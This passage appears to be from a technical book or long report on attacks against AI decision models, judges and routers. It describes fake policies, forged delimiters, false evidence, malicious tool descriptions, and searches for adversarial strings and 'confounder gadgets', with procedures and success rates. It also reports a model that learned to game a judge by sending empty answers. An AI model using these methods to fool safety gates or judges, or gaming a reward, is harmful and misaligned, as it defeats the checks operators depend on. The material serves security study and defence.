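In *Jev as a judge*, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) tested this method on Jev for Datadog Security Labs, the research group of the monitoring company Datadog. They examined how well Jev detects prompt injection and showed that fake classification policies could steer its decisions. The same method got past a gate that rates the risk of an agent's tool use in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI agents. Datadog published the work on October 15, 2026, about a month after Jev's release.

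Karo and ToxSec had recommended Jev in September for much the same job, as a cheap sensor for suspicious tool calls. An attacker who steers such a sensor could get a dangerous action classed as harmless, and a program that runs everything classed as harmless would then carry it out. Datadog's result shows that counterfeit policies can work on Jev, but a developer would still have to measure how often they work against a particular set of questions.

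Jev's input format may make the method easier to use. If a developer puts background notes in the state, such as an explanation of what the shop means by "urgent", the notes sit in the same block as the customer's message, and an attacker can imitate their layout. Keeping all the rules in the questions would leave the attacker no notes to imitate, but the false policy would still reach Jev through the state.

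The method also works on AI systems that do more than choose an answer. The AI company Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. The testers steered the browser's assistant with fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests. Faking a security mechanism is clever because a cautious model has reason to comply with a security check.

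### A forged end of the data

Developers often mark where the customer's text starts and ends, for example with a tag or a row of symbols. The model has to infer from those marks who wrote which words. An attacker can imitate the closing mark partway through the message, so everything after it seems to come from the developer.

The shop's customer might write a normal question about the parcel, imitate the mark that closes a customer's message, and then add a line formatted as a finished decision, naming the refund branch. The input now looks like a completed case, and a text-writing model that continues the pattern is likely to repeat the answer or treat the question as settled. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists the imitated mark and the fake decision among the known manual attacks, as "escape characters" and "fake completion".

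Many models use special tokens to separate the parts of a conversation. Some software converts a typed version of such a token into the token itself, so an attacker can sometimes insert a real separator instead of an imitation. In August 2024, Willison shared AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation of this problem under a heading that compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a value as a command. Developers can fix this version of the attack with ordinary code that prevents the customer's text from producing special tokens.

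That fix does not stop imitations written in ordinary characters. A model may treat a row of dashes followed by a new heading as the end of a section, because many documents in its training data use dashes that way. A developer can use a long random string that the attacker can't guess as the closing mark, but the model may still treat a good imitation as the real one.

Maloyan and Namiot's contextual attack includes a break in format before the command, so it gives a rough idea of how much a forged boundary adds. Its success rate was higher than the plain command's by about 10 points on the larger Gemma and about 9 points on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It was almost the same on the smaller Gemma and 12 points lower on Llama. The attack also added relevant-looking text, so these differences can't be attributed to the boundary alone.

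The ready-made answer may matter less against a decision model, because it doesn't continue a text. The forged boundary could still help the attacker, because a fake policy placed after it would seem to come from the developer.

Developers should look for forged delimiters even in places where they don't expect prose. Taktile (2026) published 53 injections against AI agents that make underwriting decisions, such as whether to insure an applicant. Forged delimiters are one of its four methods. The injections arrive in the user's message, structured fields, uploaded documents, the results of other tools, and file names. A program may insert a file name into the router's input without delimiters because the name seems too short to contain an attack. Taktile found that the remaining risk lay mainly in sophisticated injections inside uploaded documents.

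### False evidence

False evidence consists of untrue statements that would justify the wrong decision. The customer writes that the kettle arrived with a cracked base, when it works perfectly. The message contains no instruction and doesn't imitate the shop's rules. An honest customer with a cracked kettle could send the same words.

The attack exploits the fact that the router has only the message text to go on. Suppose 200 of the messages the shop receives each day report a broken product. Of these, 190 are truthful and the other 10 are the day's hostile messages. If the liars write like everyone else, a perfectly calibrated model should give each message a probability of 190/200, or 0.95, that the customer deserves a refund. TypeSafe AI calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", and good calibration would produce this answer.

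With a threshold of 0.9, the shop would then pay all 200 customers. The ten lies, at $100 each, would cost it $1,000 a day, compared with $20 when only 2% of attacks succeeded. The model's estimate of 0.95 is the best anyone could make from the message alone, so it hasn't made an error in the usual sense.

Suppose word spreads and the number of liars rises to 100 a day. The correct probability falls to 190/290, or about 0.66. A model that adjusted would put every claim below the threshold, and the shop would refuse the 190 honest customers along with the liars. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would pay all 290. When the two groups send messages that look the same, no threshold can separate them, and neither can a more accurate language model.

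False evidence can fail when the model has something to compare it with. In ClawTrap's *Iframe Injection*, a demonstration of attacks on browsing agents, an attacker inserts an urgent security warning into an otherwise genuine Google page. GPT-5.4 identified the warning as injected, and GLM-5 flagged it as suspicious and not official Google content. Both models presumably had enough information about Google's home page to detect that the warning was odd, but they would have no similar information about one customer's kettle.

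### Where injection ends and lying begins

The model treats the kettle lie as a fact about the customer's problem, not as an instruction or a rule, so the lie isn't prompt injection. Willison made a similar distinction in August 2026, after a reader objected to his calling an exploit against an AI agent a prompt injection. He agreed, because the agent had never followed a malicious instruction, and called the exploit "more of a confused environment attack".

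One way to find the boundary is to ask whether the customer is a proper source for the statement. The customer is a proper source on the kettle's condition, even though they may lie, but never on which branch handles broken kettles. If the customer's account of the shop's rules changes the router's answer, the customer has exercised an authority that the developer never granted.

Some statements fall between a claim and an instruction. For example, a customer may write that a manager has already approved the refund. This could be true, but it is also a request for the router to accept someone else's decision. The military-glasses page that Unit 42 found combined a false claim of prior approval with an instruction to approve the advertisement.

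The distinction matters because the remedies differ:

| What the customer adds | What has gone wrong if it works | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order to choose the refund branch | The model took an instruction from a customer | A model that gives such orders no weight |
| A false extract from the handbook | The model took a rule from a customer | Rules that come only from the developer |
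| A claim that a manager approved the refund | The program accepted a claim it could have checked | A lookup in the shop's own records |
| A claim that the kettle arrived broken | The shop paid on an unverified fact | A photograph, a returned kettle or a limit on claims |

Training a model to resist instructions addresses the first row and perhaps the second. It can't help with the last, and making the model distrust customers would hurt the honest ones. A filter that searches for commands won't flag a polite sentence about a cracked base.

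In Maloyan and Namiot's description of their method, the long-word and contextual attacks both end with a command to the judge. A developer can therefore learn little from the attacks' success rates about the harder case of messages that contain only false facts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes both as "content attacks" that don't rely on a command, and notes that filters recognise instruction attacks by command markers.

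Shops dealt with lying customers before they used language models, and a human agent might also pay for the kettle. But the agent might notice that the same customer reported a broken toaster last week. A router that reads one message at a time doesn't have that information unless the program supplies the customer's history. Even then, ordinary code should count the earlier claims, since Jev can't count reliably.

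### Options written by an attacker

In the attacks described so far, the attacker writes the request or something attached to it. Some routers also let outsiders write the descriptions of the branches. For example, an AI agent may choose among hundreds of tools from a public catalogue, each described by its maker. Similarly, a company's dispatcher may assign work to agents based on what each agent's developer says it can do.

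The model needs these descriptions because it usually has no other information about the options. Shi and colleagues describe a typical system with two steps. A retriever, which measures how similar two texts are, first compares the request with every description and keeps the closest few. The program then gives the survivors to a language model in one sequence:

`choice = model(rules + request + description 1 + ... + description k + closing rules)`

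The closing rules tell the model to return only the name of one listed tool. An attacker who has added a malicious tool to the catalogue can satisfy that requirement, because the tool's name is on the list.

A harmless version of the attack might involve a weather tool. Its maker writes a description that mentions rain, temperature, wind and tomorrow's forecast, so that it resembles almost any question about the weather and gets through the retriever. The maker then adds text meant to make the model choose this tool over the others.

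Shi and colleagues call their version of this attack ToolHijacker. They assumed an attacker who couldn't see users' requests, the other tools' descriptions, the retriever or the model, and couldn't send the system any test queries. The attacker instead built stand-ins for all of these, wrote a description that got the attacker's tool chosen in tests on the stand-ins, and published it. One version used a language model to write the description, and another used the stand-in models' internal calculations to search for effective tokens.

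With Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in, the version written by a language model got GPT-4o to choose the malicious tool in 96.43% of attempts on MetaTool, a set of test tasks for tool selection. Both versions got the tool past the retriever every time on MetaTool. Shi and colleagues tested eight language models and four retrievers.

Defences aimed at instructions did badly. When a language model had written the tool description, the attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, which trains a model to keep the developer's prompt separate from data. This is possibly because a description can get a tool chosen without ordering the model to do anything. The model's task is to pick the tool that sounds most suitable, so an attacker can describe a tool as the most accurate source for every weather question, which is false evidence or perhaps only advertising.

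This attack harms the person whose request goes to the wrong tool. That person may have asked an honest question about tomorrow's weather, so a filter on the user's message would find nothing wrong. The attacker can also wait until an agent has approved a tool and then change the tool's description. Shi and colleagues cite an example from research on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI agents. A check at the time of approval would miss the later text unless the program compared the two versions.

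The shop's router isn't exposed to this method as long as the shop's developer writes all four branch descriptions. It would be exposed if the shop let outside sellers register complaint desks and describe which complaints each one handles. A seller could then attract complaints about competitors' products, or keep complaints about its own products away from the shop.

### The banner that diverted a browsing agent

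Strangers write the options a browsing agent chooses from, because each page's authors and advertisers write the links and buttons it can click. For *Jevil in the details*, its study of Jev and similar models, the security company HiddenLayer tested a browsing agent that relied on Jev. A simple advertising banner was enough to divert the agent, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* ("Under the hood, they're LLMs") for the French technology site Numerama. The article presents the test as proof that prompt injection can work on a model that writes no text.

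One diverted agent is enough to show that a fixed set of answers doesn't prevent the attack. The test doesn't show how often a banner would succeed, or whether other agents built on Jev would make the same mistake.

A banner could divert an agent in several ways. It could contain a command, a fake rule about how to use the site, or a false notice that the page the user wants has moved. It could also just look like the most useful thing to click. A developer would need to know which of these had happened before choosing a remedy, because making an agent resist commands won't help if it merely picked the wrong link. Advertisers can buy space on pages that the agent's developer has never seen, so a list of trusted websites might not keep such a banner away from the agent.

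## Attacks found by automated search against yes-or-no judges

A program can find attack text that works on a model but makes no sense to people, unlike the kettle lie or the false handbook page. It tries thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that push the model towards the wrong answer. Most research on such searches concerns model judges that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution is correct. A gate computes its answer in much the same way as these judges.

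### How a meaningless string changes the answer

Before a language model answers, it condenses its whole input into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the logit gap of a yes-or-no judge as

`F = z_No - z_Yes = (w_No - w_Yes)·h + b`

Here z_No and z_Yes are the raw scores of the two answers, and h is the hidden state at the point where the judge answers. The model learned w_No and w_Yes in training, and both are fixed lists of numbers as long as h, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and b is a constant. The judge answers "no" when F is above zero and "yes" when it is below. The probability formula from the first section becomes p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^F).

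Suppose h had only two entries, w_No − w_Yes were (1, −2), and b were zero. A request that produces h = (2.5, 0.5) has F = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p(yes) is 0.18 and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 refuses it. The attacker adds a string that shifts h to (2.0, 1.25). This makes F = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and p(yes) 0.62, so the gate allows the request. Another string might move h much further, to (4.5, 1.5), and leave F at 1.5, because only movement along the direction of w_No − w_Yes changes F.

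A meaningless string can move h in that direction. Every token changes h a little, and training shaped those changes mainly for text like the training data. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token strings, nearly all of them absent from the training data, and the attacker needs one that lowers F far enough.

Li and colleagues compared hidden states with and without successful strings in three models. The average change pointed against w_No − w_Yes more strongly than a random change would. This is weak evidence about the cause, as they acknowledge. They examined only strings that had worked, and any string that turns "no" into "yes" must lower F.

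### Searching a judge's own likely text

Li and colleagues were worried about models in training, not outside attackers. A model that earns a reward whenever a judge approves its answer may learn to write whatever the judge approves. Their judges received a question, a response and the correct answer, and had to say whether the response matched. The search for strings that would make a judge approve a wrong response had four steps:

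1. For each of 50 questions, the program gave the model the question and a cue for the last step of a solution, and kept the 300 likeliest next tokens.
2. It extended these to two tokens and kept 200, then continued up to seven tokens, keeping fewer at each length. This produced about 690 candidates per question.
3. It put each candidate into the judge's prompt as the entire response, computed F, and kept the candidates that made F negative.
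4. It ranked those by how many questions they worked on, and then by how far they pushed F below zero.

The search needed no starting list of attacks and took 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 graphics processor for each pairing of a model with a dataset. The candidates are text that a model might plausibly write, so they have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Their perplexity was between 1 and 100, compared with 1 million to 100 million for strings found by an older gradient-based method, so a filter that looks for gibberish would probably miss them.

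Six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged responses from four datasets, mostly of mathematics problems. In 22 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset, the strings turned "no" into "yes" for more than 90% of the wrong responses. A response counted as a success if any string in the collection worked, and a collection could hold hundreds. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset, the best single string succeeded 32.7% of the time, the best 70 together 71.0%, and all 936 together 99.85%. An attacker would have to be able to resend a request 936 times to reach that last rate, and with a single try would succeed closer to 32.7% of the time.

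An attacker at a gate usually has to send more than the string, because the message must also contain the command he wants run or the advertisement he wants published. Li and colleagues tested this harder case by putting the string after a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and an attack again counts as a success if any string worked.

| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
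| --- | --- | --- |
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0.0% |

Without any string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers. Part of the drop between the columns may come from the smaller collections used for most of the general-purpose models in the second test. Even so, the second column is the better guide for a gate, and the first column doesn't predict the second. For example, Omni-Judge, which specializes in marking mathematics, looks safer than Qwen3-4B in the first column but far worse in the second.

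The strings exploited at least two weaknesses. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a chat separator, a heading for an answer, or a word such as "yes". On Omni-Judge, the success rate of strings found on other model families fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so the forged separator described in the previous section explains most of their success on that judge. On Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. That judge approved between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the dataset, when the whole response was one ordinary opening word followed by a comma.

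Retraining on the strings helped, but it did not always protect a judge against strings from other model families. Li and colleagues gave each judge 10,000 further training examples, half of which called for "no" and included the strings. For Qwen3-30B, the success rate of strings from other families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still approved 99.9% of correct answers. Omni-Judge learned to reject all the strings it had trained on, but strings from other families still succeeded 32.3% of the time, slightly more than before. Giving equal weight to nine types of string reduced this to 10.0%.

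Training a judge on more attack strings didn't always make it more resistant. After Omni-Judge was trained on ten strings spread over the nine types, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time. Training it on 50 strings, with most of the additions from two types, raised that rate to 99.9%. Another search then produced 3,954 new strings, which succeeded 12.3% of the time on the better version of Omni-Judge and 10.3% on the retrained Qwen3-30B. A developer who retrains a gate should therefore test it on strings from a new search.

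### What the attacker can see

How quickly a search succeeds depends on what the attacker learns from each attempt.

| Access | What an attempt reveals | How an attacker might get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | F itself, and how each possible token would change it | Downloading an open-weight model such as Kev |
| The returned probability | Whether a change helped, even if the answer stayed the same | Buying an account with the vendor, or using a program that displays its scores |
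| Only the answer | Whether the whole attempt worked | Watching what happens to a request |

An attacker who has the judge's weights can calculate gradients, which estimate how much F would change if one token replaced another. JudgeDeceiver (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to find text that makes a judge prefer the attacker's response. Because the attacker can't see the competing responses, the method generates substitutes and optimises the text against them. It also penalises unnatural text and tries to make the attack work wherever the response appears in the list. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that JudgeDeceiver's average success rates on open-weight judges are 89% to 99%, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten attack.

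If a gate returns probabilities, an attacker can build an attack one sentence at a time. For the gate with F at 1.5, suppose the attacker has 20 candidate sentences and room for four. Four of the 20 each lower F by 0.5, and the others do nothing. If the gate returns probabilities, adding one useful sentence raises p(yes) from 0.18 to 0.27. The attacker can find all four by testing each sentence once, then combine them, using 21 queries in total. If the gate returns only its answer, it returns "no" for every sentence alone and for any set of three. The attacker then has to try sets of four, of which there are 4,845, and would need about 2,400 attempts on average.

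Real sentences don't add up so neatly, but searches on commercial decision models use the probabilities this way. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's Decisions API, Cloudflare's Clef and two versions of Jev. For each request, they chose a wrong answer in advance and added readable text to one field. They assembled this text from parts such as a fake document boundary, a claim of authority and a statement of the answer, and used the returned probabilities to decide which combinations to pursue. With at most 256 queries per attempt, the search got the chosen answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of the cases that the model had first answered correctly, depending on the model. The median successful attack took 17 to 72 queries. At Jev's price, 256 queries of 500 tokens each would cost about half a cent.

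An attacker can find a weakness in a judge from its yes-or-no answers alone. Li and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and rewarded the small model for each "yes". In five of ten runs, the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000. Across these and ten similar runs on a second dataset, 88% of the wrongly approved responses were empty. The small model needed thousands of attempts to find this weakness, and other researchers have worked on making such searches more efficient. In *OASIS*, for example, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run several attacks that use only the target's answers, one after another, because different methods succeed on different texts.

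### Rounding or hiding the score

Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API return probabilities to two decimal places, and Clef returns four. Rounding to two decimals hides some of a search's progress. A wrong option that rises from 0.001 to 0.004 has gained about 1.4 points of raw score, but both values appear as 0.00. Birur and colleagues therefore searched first for text that lowered the leading option's probability, then for text that raised their chosen option's probability once it became visible. Their search succeeded 88.2% of the time through the Decisions API, so rounding to two decimals did not prevent the attack. They did not test the same model at both precisions, so their results don't show how much rounding slows a search.

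Honest developers need the score to set a threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every faulty case at 0.40 and every good one at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them, while the usual default of 0.50 misses every faulty case. A developer who saw only the yes-or-no answers would conclude that the model was useless. Rounding scores to two decimals would do no harm here, but it would prevent a developer from setting a threshold of 0.995 for a dangerous branch.

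The shop's customers don't need the score, so the shop can use it inside its own program and show them only the outcome. Attackers then can't read scores from the shop's replies, but they can still open their own account with the same vendor, guess the shop's question, and run the search there.

In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar strategy. They used returned scores to search on 50 practice tasks from each of four benchmarks, recorded which patterns of text worked, and had a language model adapt those patterns to new tasks without querying the target first. On Jev 1.14, the adapted text caused wrong decisions 72.0% of the time on average, and high-confidence wrong decisions 57.5% of the time. The practice tasks came from the same benchmarks as the new ones, so an attacker who knows less about the target would probably do worse. In complete agents, where a wrong decision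 doesn't always cause harm, at most 24.0% of attempts led to a violation.

If the router is an ordinary chat model, someone with an account may be able to recover the probability even when it is hidden. Some vendors let callers add a bonus to a chosen token's raw score. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a caller can find the smallest bonus that makes the token win by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a yes-or-no question, that bonus is the logit gap between the two answers. Narrowing it from a range of 16 points to within 0.01 takes 11 queries. A customer who can only send the shop a message can't use this method because they can't set the bonus.

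### From one model to another

An attacker without access to the target can search for an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Raina, Liusie and Gales showed in 2024 that this can work. They used a small open model, FlanT5-3B, to find short phrases that raised the score of any text when added to the end. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the phrases also raised scores from Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. The phrases worked less well when the judge had to compare two texts. JudgeDeceiver's strings, optimised on Llama-3-8B, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4.

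Some later attacks needed no search. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues got judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, to approve responses consisting of a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that opens a solution, up to 80% to 90% of the time according to the survey. Li and colleagues took strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter one that scores responses from 1 to 5. The share of bad responses scoring at least 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%, though the higher figure is an average over the best string at each length, and both models are Llamas. Image attacks developed on one model can also work on others, which matters because OpenAI's and Microsoft's decision models accept images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that image changes optimised on a small Qwen model raised scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

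When Li and colleagues tried strings from other models on a judge called general-verifier, it approved fewer than 4% of wrong responses. When they imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, it approved 32% of wrong responses on MATH. A judge that resists strings from other models may still be vulnerable to different ones.

In the studies surveyed by Al Masoud and colleagues, reported effects range from a 12% average fall in the detection of harmful text, after an attacker adds emojis, to 100% success for a combination of handwritten tricks against three open models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some studies count raised scores and others count wrong approvals or missed harmful content. Nearly all the judges were research set-ups. The exception is Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial service. It resisted conventional attacks, but gave average scores above 6.0 instead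 of about 1.5 when researchers combined optimised text with a long irrelevant ending.

The evidence on commercial decision models is less than three months old, and the reported attack success rates vary widely. Birur and colleagues cite two earlier studies of attacks on Jev. One, on agents, found success rates of 1.8% to 3.5%, and the other, which searched for natural-sounding additions, found 61% to 73%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found rates from 0% to 49% across 14 decision models given identical questions. Results from chat models may not transfer directly, because the search by Birur and colleagues succeeded less often against GPT-6 Luna through an ordinary chat interface (76.5%) than through the Decisions API.

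Most of these successes used readable text. Wang and colleagues write that generic or irrelevant additions often fail to overturn a decision model's confident answers, which suggests that meaningless strings may work less well against decision models than against the open-weight judges. Nobody outside TypeSafe can compute F for Jev to find out why. Birur and colleagues ran a separate search against each model, so their high success rates don't show whether an attack developed on a free model such as Kev would work on Jev.

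## Attacks on routers that choose between models

A router that chooses between language models works much like a gate, but it is meant to save money, so a successful attack often raises the company's bill. The request may be harmless, and the sender may get a better answer than the company meant to pay for.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests a month and can answer each one with a large model for $0.02 or a small one for $0.001. Using the large model for everything would cost $2,000. If a router sends 20% of the requests to the large model and the rest to the small one, the bill is $400 + $80, or $480. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, write the average cost of a request as

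`cost = φ × c_large + (1 − φ) × c_small`

where φ is the share of requests that go to the large model, and c_large and c_small are the two prices. The saving depends heavily on keeping φ low. If the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, sending it 2% of the requests makes the bill 16.9 times smaller than sending it everything. At 5% the bill is only 11.4 times smaller. An attacker who makes easy requests look hard pushes φ up.

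### Scoring the question or checking the answer

A cost-saving router can use a lightweight classifier to score how hard a query is before any model answers it, and send the query to the large model if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the router on typical queries and picks the score that the desired share of them reach. That share can change when the traffic does, even without an attacker. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that a threshold based on ordinary chat conversations sent about 98% of multiple-choice and mathematics questions to the large model, instead of the intended share of about half.

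A cascade lets the small model answer first. The program then measures how confident the small model was, for example from the probability it gave its answer, and passes the question to the large model if the confidence is below a threshold. This lets the program judge an actual answer instead of guessing from the question, but the company pays for both models on every question passed on. In the example, a cascade that passes on 20% of requests would cost $100 + $400, or $500.

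An attacker who wants a scoring router to choose the large model has to make the question look hard. In a cascade, the attacker has to make the small model less confident in its answer, even if the question is easy.

### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from computer networking for the part of a system that decides which language models to use and how. A control plane has integrity if hostile queries can't subvert those decisions. To make this testable, they write the operator's intention as a rule about a batch of requests, such as

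`requests sent to the large model / all requests ≤ ε`

With ε at 0.2, an attack succeeds if it pushes the share above 20%. Nobody has to receive a wrong answer.

An attacker who doesn't care what they ask can easily break this rule by sending many hard questions, which even a perfectly accurate router will pass to the large model. Shafran and colleagues focused on a more demanding attack, in which the attacker wants the large model to answer a particular question well, even if that question is easy. The added text therefore has to change the router's score without making the answer worse.

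### How to build a confounder gadget

A confounder gadget is a token sequence that, added to almost any query, makes a router choose the stronger model. Shafran and colleagues built theirs by trial and error:

1. They started with ten copies of one token and no query.
2. They picked one of the ten positions at random and tried 32 random tokens there.
3. They had the router score each version, and kept the one with the highest score. If no replacement beat the current version, they kept that.
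4. They repeated this up to 100 times, and stopped early if 25 rounds brought no improvement.

The average search took 58 rounds and about 1,900 router scores. For the slowest router, this took about 31 minutes on one graphics processor. The search needs the router's scores but not its gradients, and it produces a string of word fragments that is meaningless to a person.

The attacker then puts the same gadget in front of every question. Real scores don't simply add together, but as a simplified example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the gadget adds 0.4 to most scores. An easy question's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so it goes to the large model. A hard question that scores 0.7 without the gadget would go there anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to guess which questions need the gadget. Shafran and colleagues found that attaching a question often lowered the gadget's own score, so it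 helps to search for a gadget that scores well above the threshold.

### Upgrade rates on open-source routers

Shafran and colleagues tested four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project, and set each one to send about half of normal queries to the large model. They measured the upgrade rate, the share of queries headed for the small model that the gadget sent to the large one instead. The table gives each router's average upgrade rate over ten gadgets built with access to that router's scores.

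| Router | How it scores a query | Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | Multiple choice (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Compares it with past queries, weighted by likeness | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorization | Predicts how well each model suits it | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | Predicts which model's answer people would prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
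| Language model | Rates its difficulty from 1 to 5 | 73% | 95% | 94% |

None of these gadgets sent a query the wrong way, from the large model to the small one.

Gadgets built on one router also worked on the others, though less often. Over all pairs of routers, the average upgrade rate fell from about 94% to 70%. On the multiple-choice questions, transferred gadgets averaged 57%, ranging from 16% to 82% for individual pairs. The language-model router's rates on those questions were above that average, at 74% to 81%, although Shafran and colleagues write that it had the lowest rates against transferred gadgets. I therefore wouldn't choose that design for its resistance.

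The transfer results may also overstate how well the attack works, because all four routers learned from the same set of human preferences. A router trained on other data might respond to different tokens. Longer gadgets did transfer better, though, and the average rose to 84% with 50 tokens instead of ten. With five tokens, the search couldn't change the score at all.

Plain commands did much worse than gadgets. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings of an instruction to treat the query as complex. One wording, written by Google's Gemini, worked on the BERT classifier at least 98% of the time. On the matrix-factorization router, none of the four upgraded a single query, and on the mathematics questions all four redirected every query that would have gone to the large model to the small one. These routers learned to predict which model would answer better, not to follow instructions.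 An added sentence changes the score only through its resemblance to text in the training data, which can work against the attacker. A router that asks a general-purpose chat model whether a question is hard may not have the same protection, since plain commands often worked on the model judges described earlier.

### Whether the answers improve

The user gains only if the large model is noticeably better at the task. In the main tests, the "large" model was Llama-3.1-8B and the "small" one was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B. The two were about equally good at multiple-choice questions (66% and 64% correct), and gadgets made little difference there. On mathematics, where the models scored 57% and 33%, gadgets raised the routed system's accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%.

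Those last figures are higher than the 57% for the stronger model alone, so routing can't explain the whole gain. The sample of 100 questions may have been easier than the full set. The result is more convincing with GPT-4 as the large model, where accuracy on mathematics rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

The gadget rarely interfered with the model's answer. The model sometimes described part of the message as a jumble of characters, but it still answered the question. Large language models handle noisy input well, and much better than the classifiers that route requests to them.

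### Commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues also tried the 40 gadgets on commercial routing services in late 2024, using the 72 open-ended questions. They didn't know how these services computed their scores.

- Unify normally sent 49% of the questions to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral. The gadgets upgraded 79% to 91% of the rest, depending on which open-source router they came from, and the bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
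- NotDiamond upgraded only 15% to 21%. It already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, so these rates describe about 13 questions. With a different large model it sent 54% there, and the gadgets still upgraded only 13% to 16%, so it does seem to be more resistant than Unify.
- OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 gadgets moved all of these to GPT-4o, which raised the total cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 did nothing.

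A fourth service, Martian, appeared to ignore the list of models it was given, so they left it out.

OpenRouter's router was vulnerable despite the 31 failures. An attacker who could see which model had answered would need about four tries, on average, to find a working gadget, and could then use it on every question. All three services may have changed their routers since.

### Raising the bill, lowering the quality or avoiding safeguards

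Two years of further work has mostly confirmed that attackers can easily get routers to choose the larger model. The Route to Rome attack (2026) targets routers whose internals the attacker can't see, as is the case for most users of a commercial service. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the large model, and compares attacks with three aims: raising the operator's costs, worsening other users' answers, and sending a harmful request to a less guarded model. It also presents a detector for such attacks.

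The table shows how often the attacks changed the route of mathematics questions. In the columns marked "scores", the attacker could see the router's scores and used the search by Shafran and colleagues. In the columns marked "no scores", GPT-4o was given questions of the desired difficulty and then wrote a readable opening.

| Router | To the large model, scores | To the large model, no scores | To the small model, scores | To the small model, no scores |
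| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| Language model | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

The "no scores" columns probably overstate the attacker's success. Zhang and colleagues chose the example questions using stand-in routers, which were the same four routers they then attacked. An attacker facing an unfamiliar router would have less information. The readable openings are still a concern because a filter that looks for gibberish lets them through.

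On most of these routers, raising a query's score was easier than lowering it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare words and odd text make a query look more complex whatever the attacker intends. When they searched for text that would send multiple-choice questions to the small model, the language-model router sent that model 32.5% of them, down from 50%. They also examined that router's internal state for about 1,100 easy questions and a similar number of hard ones. With a gadget in front, the easy questions produced internal states closer to those of the hard questions than to those of other easy ones.

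A small rise in the score can be enough to redirect a question. On the similarity router, the gadgets raised the estimated chance that the large model would give the better answer by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 87 on the matrix-factorization router. That small rise still sent 89.6% of the questions bound for the small model to the large one. The similarity router gives nearly all questions about the same score, so many sit just below the threshold. A developer can check for this weakness by plotting the scores of ordinary queries before setting a threshold.

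An attacker has reason to lower the quality of answers only when someone else receives them. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who intercepts users' requests and adds text to them. Anyone able to do that could also read the requests or change the questions, so I find it more plausible that an attacker would plant a passage in a shared document, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shafran and colleagues tested this.

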